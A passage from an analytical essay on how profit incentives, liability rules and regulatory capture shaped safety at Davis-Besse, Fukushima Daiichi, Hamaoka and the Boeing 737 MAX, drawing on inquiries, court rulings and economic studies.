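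The two sides disagreed less than this exchange suggests. George Mulley of the Inspector General's office stood by the report, but told ENR that it contained no accusation that the staff had given money too much weight or sacrificed public safety. The Inspector General also acknowledged that the relevant staff had unanimously agreed that waiting raised no major safety concern. They still disagreed about whether FirstEnergy's costs had made the staff more willing to accept a weak estimate. The costs may have had this effect, since the staff accepted the estimate even though it failed the agency's usual test, but nobody has shown that the staff would have insisted on a December shutdown if it had cost nothing.

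The delay also matters less than one might think from the argument over it, because it left the reactor running for 47 more days with a hole that had taken years to form. An inspector who understood the deposits in 2000 could have prevented far more of the danger than a shutdown on 31 December would have.

NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* records that the NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5m, then the largest fine in its history, and that the company paid another $28m in a settlement with the Department of Justice. In the 2006 settlement, FirstEnergy accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC in 2001 while arguing for the delay. The case therefore involved hidden information as well as misjudgement. Nobody knew about the hole, but people at the plant knew more about the state of the head and the limits of past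 inspections than they told the regulator.

### Reactors sold to competitive firms

Several US states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s and early 2000s, which provided a better test than a single plant could of whether profit makes reactors less safe in general. Until then, regulated utilities had owned the plants and charged prices based on their costs. About half of the country's reactors then passed to independent producers, which sold power at market prices, while the rest stayed under price regulation. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would compromise safety to save money.

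Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare reactors that were sold to competitive firms with those that were not. Suppose the sold reactors went from 1.0 unsafe events a year to 0.6, while the others went from 1.0 to 0.8. The method assumes that the sold reactors would also have improved by 0.2 without the sales, so it attributes only the remaining 0.2 to them. This is valid if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Hausman also adjusted for differences in the plants' size and technology.

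Safety did not get worse after the sales and probably improved. Hausman reported fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that signal a malfunction, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less exposure of workers to radiation, though the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the same sales raised output by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation*, published in 2019, replicated the rise in output. This rise makes the safety results more impressive, because a reactor that runs for more hours has more chances to malfunction.

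Hausman's explanation is that accidents and breakdowns cost a competitive owner more. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so once it is built, nearly every hour of operation is profitable. If the owner of a 900-megawatt reactor sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour and spends $15 to produce it, the owner loses $540,000 each day the reactor is idle. A two-year closure, about as long as Davis-Besse's, would cost $394m, roughly twelve times the fines FirstEnergy paid. A utility under price regulation may recover much of such a loss from its customers, so it has less reason to prevent one.

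Producing power and maintaining the plant fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's case of two tasks that help each other, so rewarding output also encourages maintenance. But the nozzle inspection at Davis-Besse required a shutdown, and an owner that loses $540,000 a day while the reactor is idle has a strong reason to postpone an inspection if it thinks the danger is remote. The same incentive can therefore improve maintenance and discourage inspections that require a shutdown.

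Hausman's results are consistent with a study of aviation and railways in the United States and nuclear power in Britain, which found no widespread safety lapses after deregulation, according to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*.

The evidence of an improvement is weaker than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the main measure, unplanned emergency shutdowns, after correcting what they regarded as errors in method and data. The benefit of the sales became much smaller and less statistically significant. It was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only data from before 2008. An effect that depends on two years of data is weak evidence that competition makes reactors safer. Hausman (2019) responded to the criticisms in *Comment*, in the same volume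 of the journal.

Lei and Tsai still found a benefit from the sales, though a smaller one, so their result does not suggest that the sales did harm. But neither study measures the risk of a catastrophe directly. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small events also have a lower risk of disaster. Davis-Besse casts doubt on that assumption, because the growing hole caused no problems while the reactor was running and a count of emergency shutdowns would have missed it.

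Hausman also cautioned that an owner expecting to close a plant soon has few future profits to protect and may skip repairs, and that the mechanism relies on a strong regulator that can shut an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could keep earning money from a dangerous reactor.

### What an operator pays after an accident

Lost output gives owners a reason to avoid accidents, but that loss does not include the harm to neighbours. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much of that harm nuclear operators pay for. They carry a fixed amount of insurance for damage outside the plant and owe nothing beyond it. Even a wealthy company is therefore in much the same position as a judgment-proof one, which cannot pay for all the harm it causes. The economist Anthony Heyes concluded that the Act had largely removed individual operators' liability for damage outside the plant.

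*Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) describes how the cover worked at the time. Each plant bought $160m of private insurance. If an accident cost more than that, the owners of the country's roughly 100 reactors each paid up to $5m per reactor afterwards. These payments, called retrospective premiums, brought the total cover to $660m. Congress has since raised the sums considerably but kept the two layers.

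Every owner paid the same retrospective premium, including the one whose reactor had failed. To see how this affected safety, Dubin and Rothwell modelled a company deciding when to install safety equipment that regulators had ordered without setting a deadline. The company had an incentive to wait because the equipment would get cheaper as other companies adopted it. They assumed the equipment would cut a reactor's yearly chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%.

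| Payment per reactor after any accident | Discount for reactors with the equipment | Best time to install it |
|---|---|---|
| $5m | None | After 3.81 years |
| $5m | 30% | About two months sooner |
| $65m | None | After 3.58 years |
| $65m | 30% | After 1.65 years |

Raising the payment thirteenfold brought installation forward by less than three months, whereas adding the discount to the higher payment more than halved the wait. The higher payment had little effect on its own because an owner usually pays for an accident at someone else's reactor, which it can do little to prevent. With a payment of $65m, the equipment saves its owner only $1,950 a year in expected payments, because it lowers the risk at just one reactor out of 100. A 30% discount applies whichever reactor fails, so with a 3% chance each year of an accident somewhere, it is worth about $585,000 a year.

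The premium for private insurance varied only slightly with a plant's safety record. It averaged about $800,000 a year, and a good record could reduce it by at most 20%, or $160,000. Dubin and Rothwell expected a utility that lost its reactor to bear about $100m a year for replacement power, even after charging customers for most of the cost, so the largest annual discount was worth less than one day of that loss.

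These results come from a model with assumed costs, not from observations of what companies did. The cap weakens owners' incentive to prevent accidents most where an accident would do great damage outside the plant. It matters less for accidents that stay inside the plant, because owners still have strong reasons to fear a large one. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 cost the owner more than it cost the public. The clean-up alone was expected to cost $1bn, and state regulators would not let the company earn a return on the site's undamaged second reactor until it restarted in 1985.

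### Inspection by other operators

The shared premium also gives owners a reason to care about safety at one another's reactors. On the figures above, an owner of one reactor would expect to pay $1.95m a year at the $65m level, 99% of it because of accidents at other reactors. An accident at one plant could also turn the public against nuclear power in general. But no company has the authority to inspect a rival's plant, and each would prefer that somebody else paid for the inspection.

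After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit plants, look for weaknesses and grade what they find. The grades stay confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. Experienced operators on these teams can criticise poor practice without having to prove that it breaks a rule, which formal regulation often does not allow.

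The evidence that INPO works is mostly indirect. The Hoover Institution's *Economics Working Paper WP12102* compares nuclear power with banking and finds that the recent US nuclear safety record appears better. Close monitoring by peers is a plausible reason, but the two industries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of monitoring.

Davis-Besse is evidence against relying on peer inspection alone, since INPO had existed for more than two decades when workers found the hole. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the wider industry and the NRC itself had all failed to adequately study relevant experience at other plants. Spreading such experience is one of INPO's main jobs. Peer inspectors are better placed to notice a plant that falls below the industry's standards than a danger that the whole industry underrates.

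### A regulator with fewer inspection hours

*Uranium Triangle*, a 2022 study of reactor licensing, gives some support to Hausman's condition of a strong regulator. It found that reactors with longer licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, even after adjusting for many other differences. This is a correlation, and a long review may reflect a cautious owner as well as a demanding regulator.

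The NRC is now reducing its scrutiny of operating reactors. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required it to make oversight more efficient, and President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. In response, the agency's staff proposed cutting routine inspection at a typical site by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, justified the cut by citing the industry's improving record. The number of events that could have led to serious accidents had fallen by about 60% in 25 years, and the number of emergency shutdowns by about half. The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March 2026, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

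Some of the details recall Davis-Besse:

- Inspectors will spend fewer hours reviewing boric acid corrosion. The danger may well be smaller than in 2002, because the NRC has since tightened its inspection rules for vessel heads and many plants have installed new heads made with alloys that resist cracking.
- A problem at a plant will appear as a finding in a public inspection report only if it had some actual effect. A loss of safety margin that leaves equipment working will count as minor. Acid deposits on a head that was still holding might have fallen into that category before anyone traced their source. Companies must still correct minor problems. The official who signed for the NRC's Region III, which covers Ohio, did not concur with the plan.
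- The staff wanted to drop the regular team inspection of how well plants find and fix their own problems. The commissioners kept it, but every three years instead of two, with two inspectors instead of four, and covering one area instead of four, as Obadina and Siwy, in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, explain.

The staff openly acknowledged drawbacks, which King says include that inspectors may miss some hidden faults and may be slower to find the early causes of declining safety. The argument for the cuts resembles the reasoning that failed in Ohio, where a good rating led to fewer inspections and so to fewer chances of discovering that the rating was wrong. The argument is stronger this time because it draws on 25 years of data from the whole fleet, including shutdowns, which are hard to hide. But those data provide little evidence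 of slow damage that has not yet affected a reactor's operation.

The NRC is also phasing out the mock terrorist attacks that it runs at every plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists criticised this decision in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). In November 2026 the NRC narrowed the role of its independent committee of reactor experts to novel and safety-significant issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, has argued that it must license reactors faster because demand for electricity is soaring (Acharya, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, 2026). Much of the pressure on the NRC comes from the president and Congress, so this is not a simple case of regulatory capture, although King lists responsiveness to the industry's wish for less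 oversight as an advantage of the plan.

The NRC can still close an unsafe plant, and it will keep two resident inspectors at each site, so Hausman's condition holds in law, but whether it holds in practice also depends on what the agency knows. In 2001 the NRC had the power to shut Davis-Besse and had drafted the order, but it did not know the condition of the vessel head. With fewer inspection hours, it will have to rely more on what operators choose to tell it.

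In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats in Congress, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, asked Nieh what decline in safety would make the NRC restore a requirement it had removed. The NRC's staff plan to review the new inspection programme by December 2028, less than three years after the vote. The corrosion at Davis-Besse probably went on for longer than that before anyone found it.

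## Fukushima: TEPCO and the regulators who supervised it

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in north-eastern Japan. The flood cut power to the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The wave was more than 15 metres high and more than 110,000 people were evacuated, according to the *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) from the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, an inquiry set up by the cabinet.

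The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2008 of a calculation that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. Its engineers wanted to build defences, but its managers put off the decision for more than two and a half years, far longer than the few extra weeks for which the US regulator had let Davis-Besse run. A parliamentary commission blamed collusion between TEPCO and its regulators.

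### From 6 metres to 15.7

| Height above sea level | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 4 m | Ground where the seawater pumps stood |
| 5.4–6.1 m | TEPCO's tsunami estimate of 2002 |
| About 9 m | TEPCO's calculation of December 2008, based on the Jogan tsunami of the year 869 |
| 10 m | Ground around reactors 1 to 4 |
| 15.7 m | Calculation of spring 2008, based on a government earthquake evaluation |
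| More than 15 m | The tsunami of 11 March 2011 |

The 2002 estimate used a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and TEPCO says it took the measures the estimate required. The method assumed that no major tsunami earthquake would occur off Fukushima. In July 2002, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that such an earthquake, of about magnitude 8.2, could occur anywhere along a long stretch of the ocean trench, including off Fukushima.

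In September 2006 the government told power companies to check their plants against a revised safety guide, including for tsunamis with a very low probability of striking during a plant's lifetime. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026), a chapter of an independent ten-year review of the accident, reconstructs what TEPCO did next, largely from court evidence that became public between 2017 and 2019.

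TEPCO's civil engineers decided around December 2007 to use the government's evaluation. When the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate arrived the following spring, they began studying a breakwater and a seawall. Their superiors were sceptical. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the second most senior manager in their department, told prosecutors that he had thought building for such a wave was unrealistic. Masao Yoshida, who headed the department and later ran the plant during the accident, told the cabinet's inquiry that a possibility raised by academics was not enough to base a design on.

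On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the government's evaluation, and to keep the old design height until the society finished. Makoto Takao, who managed the survey group, testified that he "lost heart". His subordinate Toshimichi Kaneto expected the study to confirm the need for defences, because he knew of nothing that contradicted the government's evaluation. Another manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as "buying time". In 2009 the group proposed a team from several departments to plan defences, and the company rejected that proposal too.

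The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew less than TEPCO but enough to question the company. In June 2009 an expert on one of NISA's panels demanded to know why TEPCO's interim safety report had ignored the Jogan tsunami. TEPCO had left tsunamis for the final version. NISA approved the interim report the next month, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. TEPCO told NISA about the 15.7-metre calculation on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster, at a meeting that lasted less than an hour.

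### The parliamentary commission's finding

The economist George Stigler made the idea of regulatory capture famous in 1971 by arguing that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Even without bribes, officials may sincerely share a company's view because the company supplies most of what they know, or because a strict decision would hurt them too.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed ten people to investigate the accident, including a seismologist, a chemist and two lawyers. They held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) calls the accident "manmade" and attributes it to collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The commission said that TEPCO had captured its regulators.

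The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated nuclear safety, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. An official who closed a reactor would have undermined the ministry's policy. Staff rotated between NISA and other parts of the ministry, and some officials moved to the industry. Toru Ishida, who had led the ministry's energy agency, became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011, months after leaving the government.

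The regulators also depended on the companies' expertise. The commission found that regulators had told operators not to worry about a long loss of all power, because it was improbable, and had then asked them to write the justification for leaving it out of the rules. A committee that included power company employees produced the 2002 tsunami method.

TEPCO and its regulators both feared lawsuits and shutdowns. A stricter rule for existing reactors would have implied that they had been unsafe all along, which could have helped residents who were suing to close them. It would also have embarrassed the officials who had approved the plants. The commission concluded that TEPCO resisted new rules because they could interrupt operations and weaken its position in court.

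The request for a justification is strong evidence of capture, because the regulators had already reached the conclusion they asked the industry to defend. The commission also found that NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, but had given TEPCO no specific instructions. Capture cannot fully explain the July 2008 decision, since NISA did not know about the 15.7-metre calculation. It better explains why TEPCO could keep the calculation to itself, and why NISA accepted a safety report that left out tsunamis.

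The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, gave a different explanation in the foreword to the English version, blaming Japanese habits of obedience and reluctance to question authority. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), a scholarly comparison of the inquiries, notes that the Japanese foreword did not directly mention culture. But TEPCO's engineers questioned authority twice, and their superiors overruled them.

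### Capture, scientific doubt or hindsight

The cabinet's inquiry, which interviewed 772 people, used milder language. Its *Wrap-up and Recommendations* named the earthquake and tsunami as the major direct causes, and counted insufficient preparation by TEPCO and NISA among the factors that made the accident so serious. *Lessons From Fukushima* compared both official inquiries with a private one and TEPCO's own. Each sponsor suspected the others of bias, and the comparison found some, but the four inquiries broadly agreed on the fundamental problems. They agreed less about motives, and none had the court testimony from TEPCO's engineers. That testimony shows that some of the engineers had calculated a wave as high as the one that struck, although TEPCO's inquiry claimed in June 2012 that the company's staff "could not possibly have imagined" such an earthquake and tsunami.

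Managers had reason to doubt the 15.7-metre estimate. No historical record showed a large tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, and the Headquarters had rated its confidence in that part of its evaluation as fairly low. The estimate's close match with the actual wave also makes the calculation look better than it was, because it assumed an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2. The actual earthquake was magnitude 9.0 and released about 16 times as much energy.

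Doubt about the science can justify further study, but it does not explain why TEPCO did so little to protect the plant while it waited. Watertight doors and a generator on higher ground would have cost far less than a seawall. One generator at the plant, cooled by air instead of seawater, survived the flood and kept supplying reactor 6. Doubt also does not explain why TEPCO waited until March 2011 to tell NISA about the calculation, since a company that was merely unsure of the science could have shared the figure and asked for advice.

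The owner of Tokai Daini, a nuclear plant further down the coast, raised the wall around its seawater pumps after the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate. The work was almost complete when the 2011 tsunami arrived. One pump flooded, but the others kept working and the reactor cooled safely. The tsunami there was much lower than at Fukushima Daiichi, and the wall was much cheaper than anything that would have protected that plant. Still, the case shows that a Japanese operator could act on uncertain estimates before 2011, without the benefit of hindsight.

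There is also some direct evidence of a financial motive. In a statement to prosecutors that lawyers read out at the criminal trial, Yamashita described a fear that the authorities would make TEPCO stop the reactors until it had finished the defences. An earthquake in 2007 had already closed the company's largest plant. The court did not accept all of his statement. The managers' doubts were probably sincere, but they had a strong interest in doubting, and nobody outside the company could challenge them.

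### The executives in court

Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel twice voted to indict three former executives: Muto, the chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and Ichiro Takekuro. They were charged with professional negligence over the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019 because it doubted that the government's earthquake evaluation was reliable enough. The High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023, and the Supreme Court confirmed them on 5 March 2025, according to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, an account by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC. Katsumata had died before the final ruling.

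In July 2022, however, the Tokyo District Court ordered the same three men and a former president, Masataka Shimizu, to pay TEPCO 13.32 trillion yen ($97bn) in a civil suit that Fortune (2022) reported was brought by 48 shareholders. The Tokyo High Court cancelled the order on 6 June 2025, holding that the long-term tsunami predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate action, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal.

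The outcome depended partly on which precaution a court considered. The High Court weighed the effects of halting the reactors, including less electricity and higher prices, so it needed strong evidence of danger to justify a halt. The shareholders had argued for smaller steps, such as moving emergency power to higher ground, according to AFP's *$92 bn damage order against ex-bosses of Fukushima operator overturned* (2025). Weaker evidence would justify those steps.

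The Supreme Court had separately ruled in June 2022, by three judges to one, that the state was not liable to the victims. The majority reasoned that even if the regulator had ordered a seawall, it would probably have failed, because the real tsunami was much larger than the one forecast. The ruling concerned whether an order would have prevented the accident, so it does not show that NISA supervised TEPCO well.

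Even if the civil award of 13 trillion yen had survived, its size would have added little deterrence, because executives cannot pay more than they own. If each of the four men had owned 1bn yen, together they could have paid 0.03% of the award. An executive with 1bn yen who put the chance of a disastrous tsunami at 1 in 1,000 a year would expect to lose 1m yen a year, whether the court awarded 10bn yen or 13 trillion. Prison or public disgrace can deter people who could never pay such damages, but the acquittals suggest that Japanese courts will rarely convict when the warning was a disputed forecast.

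### A regulator outside the ministry

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a five-member commission outside the industry ministry. The regulator gained the power to apply new standards to old reactors. By then nearly every reactor in the country had stopped, and each had to pass a review before it could restart. Companies now had to show that a reactor was safe before running it again, whereas TEPCO had kept Fukushima Daiichi running while it studied whether the plant was safe.

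The NRA has also enforced deadlines. TEPCO planned to restart reactor 7 at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2025, but it was years behind in building a required back-up facility and would have had to stop the reactor again by October. CNIC reported that TEPCO switched to reactor 6 instead. NISA, by contrast, had silently accepted long delays to earthquake reinforcement at Fukushima.

Changing the regulator did not ensure that a company would listen to its own staff. Okuyama judged TEPCO's own reform to be only halfway done. The main accident reports and the company's 2013 reform plan left out the details of how managers had overruled the engineers, so nobody had drawn lessons from them.

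### Earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, has been idle since 2011. The company applied to restart two reactors in 2014 and 2015, and the review required it to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might face. It told the NRA that it had simulated 20 earthquake waves and chosen the one closest to their average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that an outside panel of lawyers found employees had first chosen the wave they wanted, then selected 19 others that made it look average. The panel found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

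The trick was hard to detect from the submitted file. Suppose honest simulations average 1,000 units of shaking, but an employee picks a wave of 800 and then adds 19 others that also average 800. A reviewer who checks whether the chosen wave is close to the average of the 20 will find that it is. The reviewer could discover the problem only from the discarded simulations, which the company held.

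The panel also found that senior managers had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the permit team over the slow review, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026). This fits the multitask problem, since managers could see whether the review was advancing but not whether the data were genuine. The reform also gave owners more to gain from misleading the reviewer, because a reactor earns nothing until it passes.

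Anger over a slow review may have kept the falsification going, but it cannot have started it. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that the falsification began by about 2012, before Chubu had filed any application. Senior managers dismissed concerns that staff raised internally in 2019 and 2021.

The NRA reviewed the applications for about a decade without finding the fraud. Its inquiry began in February 2025 with a whistleblower's tip (Republic World, 2026). Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reports that Chubu continued the fraud after the inquiry had opened. Chubu also overwrote data, which led the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, to suspect a cover-up.

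In September 2026 Chubu's president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company decided to withdraw its applications. The personal penalties were modest. According to the Jiji Press report *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026), Satoru Katsuno, president at the time of the misconduct, was asked to voluntarily return the equivalent of three months' pay. A former head of the nuclear civil engineering department must return a year's salary.

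The NRA has been much tougher on the company. On 9 December 2026 all five commissioners voted to withhold safety reviews of Hamaoka even if Chubu reapplies, and a preliminary assessment put the violation at the most serious of four levels, according to *Hamaoka N-Plant Safety Screenings Could Face Lengthy Delay* (2026). The government of Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was pushing for faster restarts at the time, and NISA would have found it much harder to resist that pressure from inside the industry ministry. The NRA's staff also proposed a further investigation of 1,000 to 2,000 hours into Chubu, whose employees had tried to raise the alarm six years before the regulator heard of the problem.

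## The Boeing 737 MAX: sales promises, schedules and delegated certification

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, a faulty sensor set off flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Few 737 MAX pilots knew that MCAS existed, because Boeing had taken it out of their manual.

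The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated most of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing employees, whereas the regulator that Chubu Electric deceived at Hamaoka reviewed the data itself.

The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and they often argue a one-sided case. The internal emails and minutes they quote are stronger evidence than their conclusions.

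### The promise of no simulator training

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with more efficient engines. The following July, American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing launched the 737 MAX within weeks. A completely new aircraft would have taken years longer, so Boeing put larger engines on a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967.

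Updating an old design had another commercial advantage, because an airline could move its 737 pilots to the new version cheaply. The FAA grades the extra training pilots need on a scale from A (reading printed material) to E. Level B can be done on a computer, without a flight simulator. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that Level B was a "design objective" for the MAX.

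In December 2011 Boeing agreed with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer, to take at least $1m off the price of each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200m and $391m. In July 2014 Boeing announced that 737 pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA decided whether to require one.

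The promise influenced engineering decisions. In 2013 an engineer proposed a back-up airspeed indicator like the one on Boeing's 787. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. In June 2013 a group of employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, if they called it a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". The minutes are the clearest evidence that a commercial goal affected what Boeing told its regulator.

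Boeing also rewarded people for results it could easily measure. After the first flight in 2016, it gave Teal restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule. It gave its technical pilots an award for their work on the Level B training. Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, wrote to a colleague in 2017 that he had saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of simulator training.

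### What Boeing knew about MCAS

The MAX's larger engines and their new position made the aircraft less stable in some manoeuvres. The MCAS software was meant to correct this. When a sensor on the fuselage measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so it could not detect a false reading by comparing them.

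Several people at Boeing noticed parts of the danger before either crash.

| Date | Event | Who was not told |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic" | The FAA, airlines and their pilots |
| December 2015 | An employee asked whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS | The FAA |
| 30 March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed | The FAA officials who set pilot training |
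| Later the same day | Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed | Pilots |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, engineers asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem, and colleagues decided it was not | The FAA |
| August 2017 | Boeing reported to its supplier that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the aircraft | The FAA and airlines, until after the first crash |

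FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react to such a fault within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request to change the manual. FAA test pilots in another office knew about the redesign but did not tell the training officials.

Teal approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the 2012 test had gone badly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him. This resembles the "structural secrecy" that Vaughan described at NASA.

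The money at stake is also evidence against the idea that Boeing deliberately gambled with lives. The crashes and the grounding that followed cost it more than $20bn, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), by its Democratic staff. A company that understood the danger should have accepted it to save at most $391m on the Southwest contract only if doing so raised the chance of such a disaster by less than about 2 percentage points. More probably, the training goal discouraged people from asking questions whose answers might have required simulator training. That explains the silence about MCAS well, but the reliance on one sensor less well, since the aircraft already carried two.

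Mistakes outside Boeing contributed to the first crash. MCAS had activated on the same aircraft during a flight the day before, and the crew survived because a third pilot in the cockpit told them to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

After that crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months after the estimate. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada did. It allowed flights again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors, and it required pilots to train in a simulator.

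### Working for the FAA on Boeing's payroll

The FAA has delegated some of its work to manufacturers' employees for more than 50 years. It has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, and the people who know a design best usually work for the company that made it. The FAA is supposed to check new and safety-critical items itself.

Until the 2000s, the FAA appointed individual engineers at each company, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization programme in 2005 and had fully introduced it by 2009. Under this programme, Boeing chose and managed about 1,500 authorised representatives itself, and their questions to the FAA passed through Boeing managers and advisers. A panel of international regulators counted 24 engineers in the FAA office that oversaw them, or one for every 62 representatives. In 2013 the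 FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The representatives therefore had two principals, as in Bernheim and Whinston's model. Boeing controlled their pay and promotion. The FAA could withdraw their authority, but it rarely did, and one withdrawal took more than three years. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that under the earlier one he would have lost his livelihood if he had not made the decisions the FAA would have made.

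Boeing's own figures suggest that many representatives felt the conflict. It surveyed them in November 2016, as the MAX neared certification, and a whistleblower gave the results to the House committee:

- More than 520 representatives took part.
- 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and four-fifths of those had perceived it more than once.
- 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.
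- 97% understood how to report it, a figure that Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, stressed when Congress questioned him.

The 39% comes to about 200 people. If Boeing had 1,500 representatives at the time and nobody who skipped the survey had felt pressure, the true share would be about 14%. That would still be a lot of people feeling pressure while checking aircraft on the government's behalf. But the survey measured perceived pressure and does not show how often anyone gave way to it.

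The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found four issues with the MAX that representatives knew about but apparently did not report to the FAA, including the 2012 simulator test and the broken alert. Several representatives had raised concerns inside Boeing, and in most of these cases no rule required them to tell the FAA. It is hard to tell from the documents whether fear or habit kept them from doing so.

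### When FAA managers overruled their specialists

FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own staff. On the MAX, FAA specialists worried that fragments from an exploding engine could cut the cable that controls the rudder. At least six refused to endorse Boeing's method for showing that the design met the rules. In January 2017 an expert panel agreed that the method fell short of the minimum level of safety, and a review board backed the panel. A senior manager approved the design anyway. FAA managers also overruled specialists about lightning protection on the 787.

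Neither MAX crash involved the rudder cable, so it is still unclear who was right about it. An earlier dispute, over the 787's lithium batteries, was settled when the batteries failed. According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, a colleague had proposed enclosing them in a steel box in case of fire, but managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who decided against it. In January 2013 two batteries caught fire or gave off smoke, and the FAA grounded the 787 until Boeing fitted a steel box.

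The House staff called Boeing's relationship with the FAA regulatory capture, as Japan's parliamentary commission had said of TEPCO and its regulators. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX's certification had complied with the rules. An unfinished FAA review, drafted between the two crashes, concluded that Boeing's disclosures to the agency about MCAS had also complied. The staff largely accepted that no rule had required some of the disclosures, but argued that the rules were at fault if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

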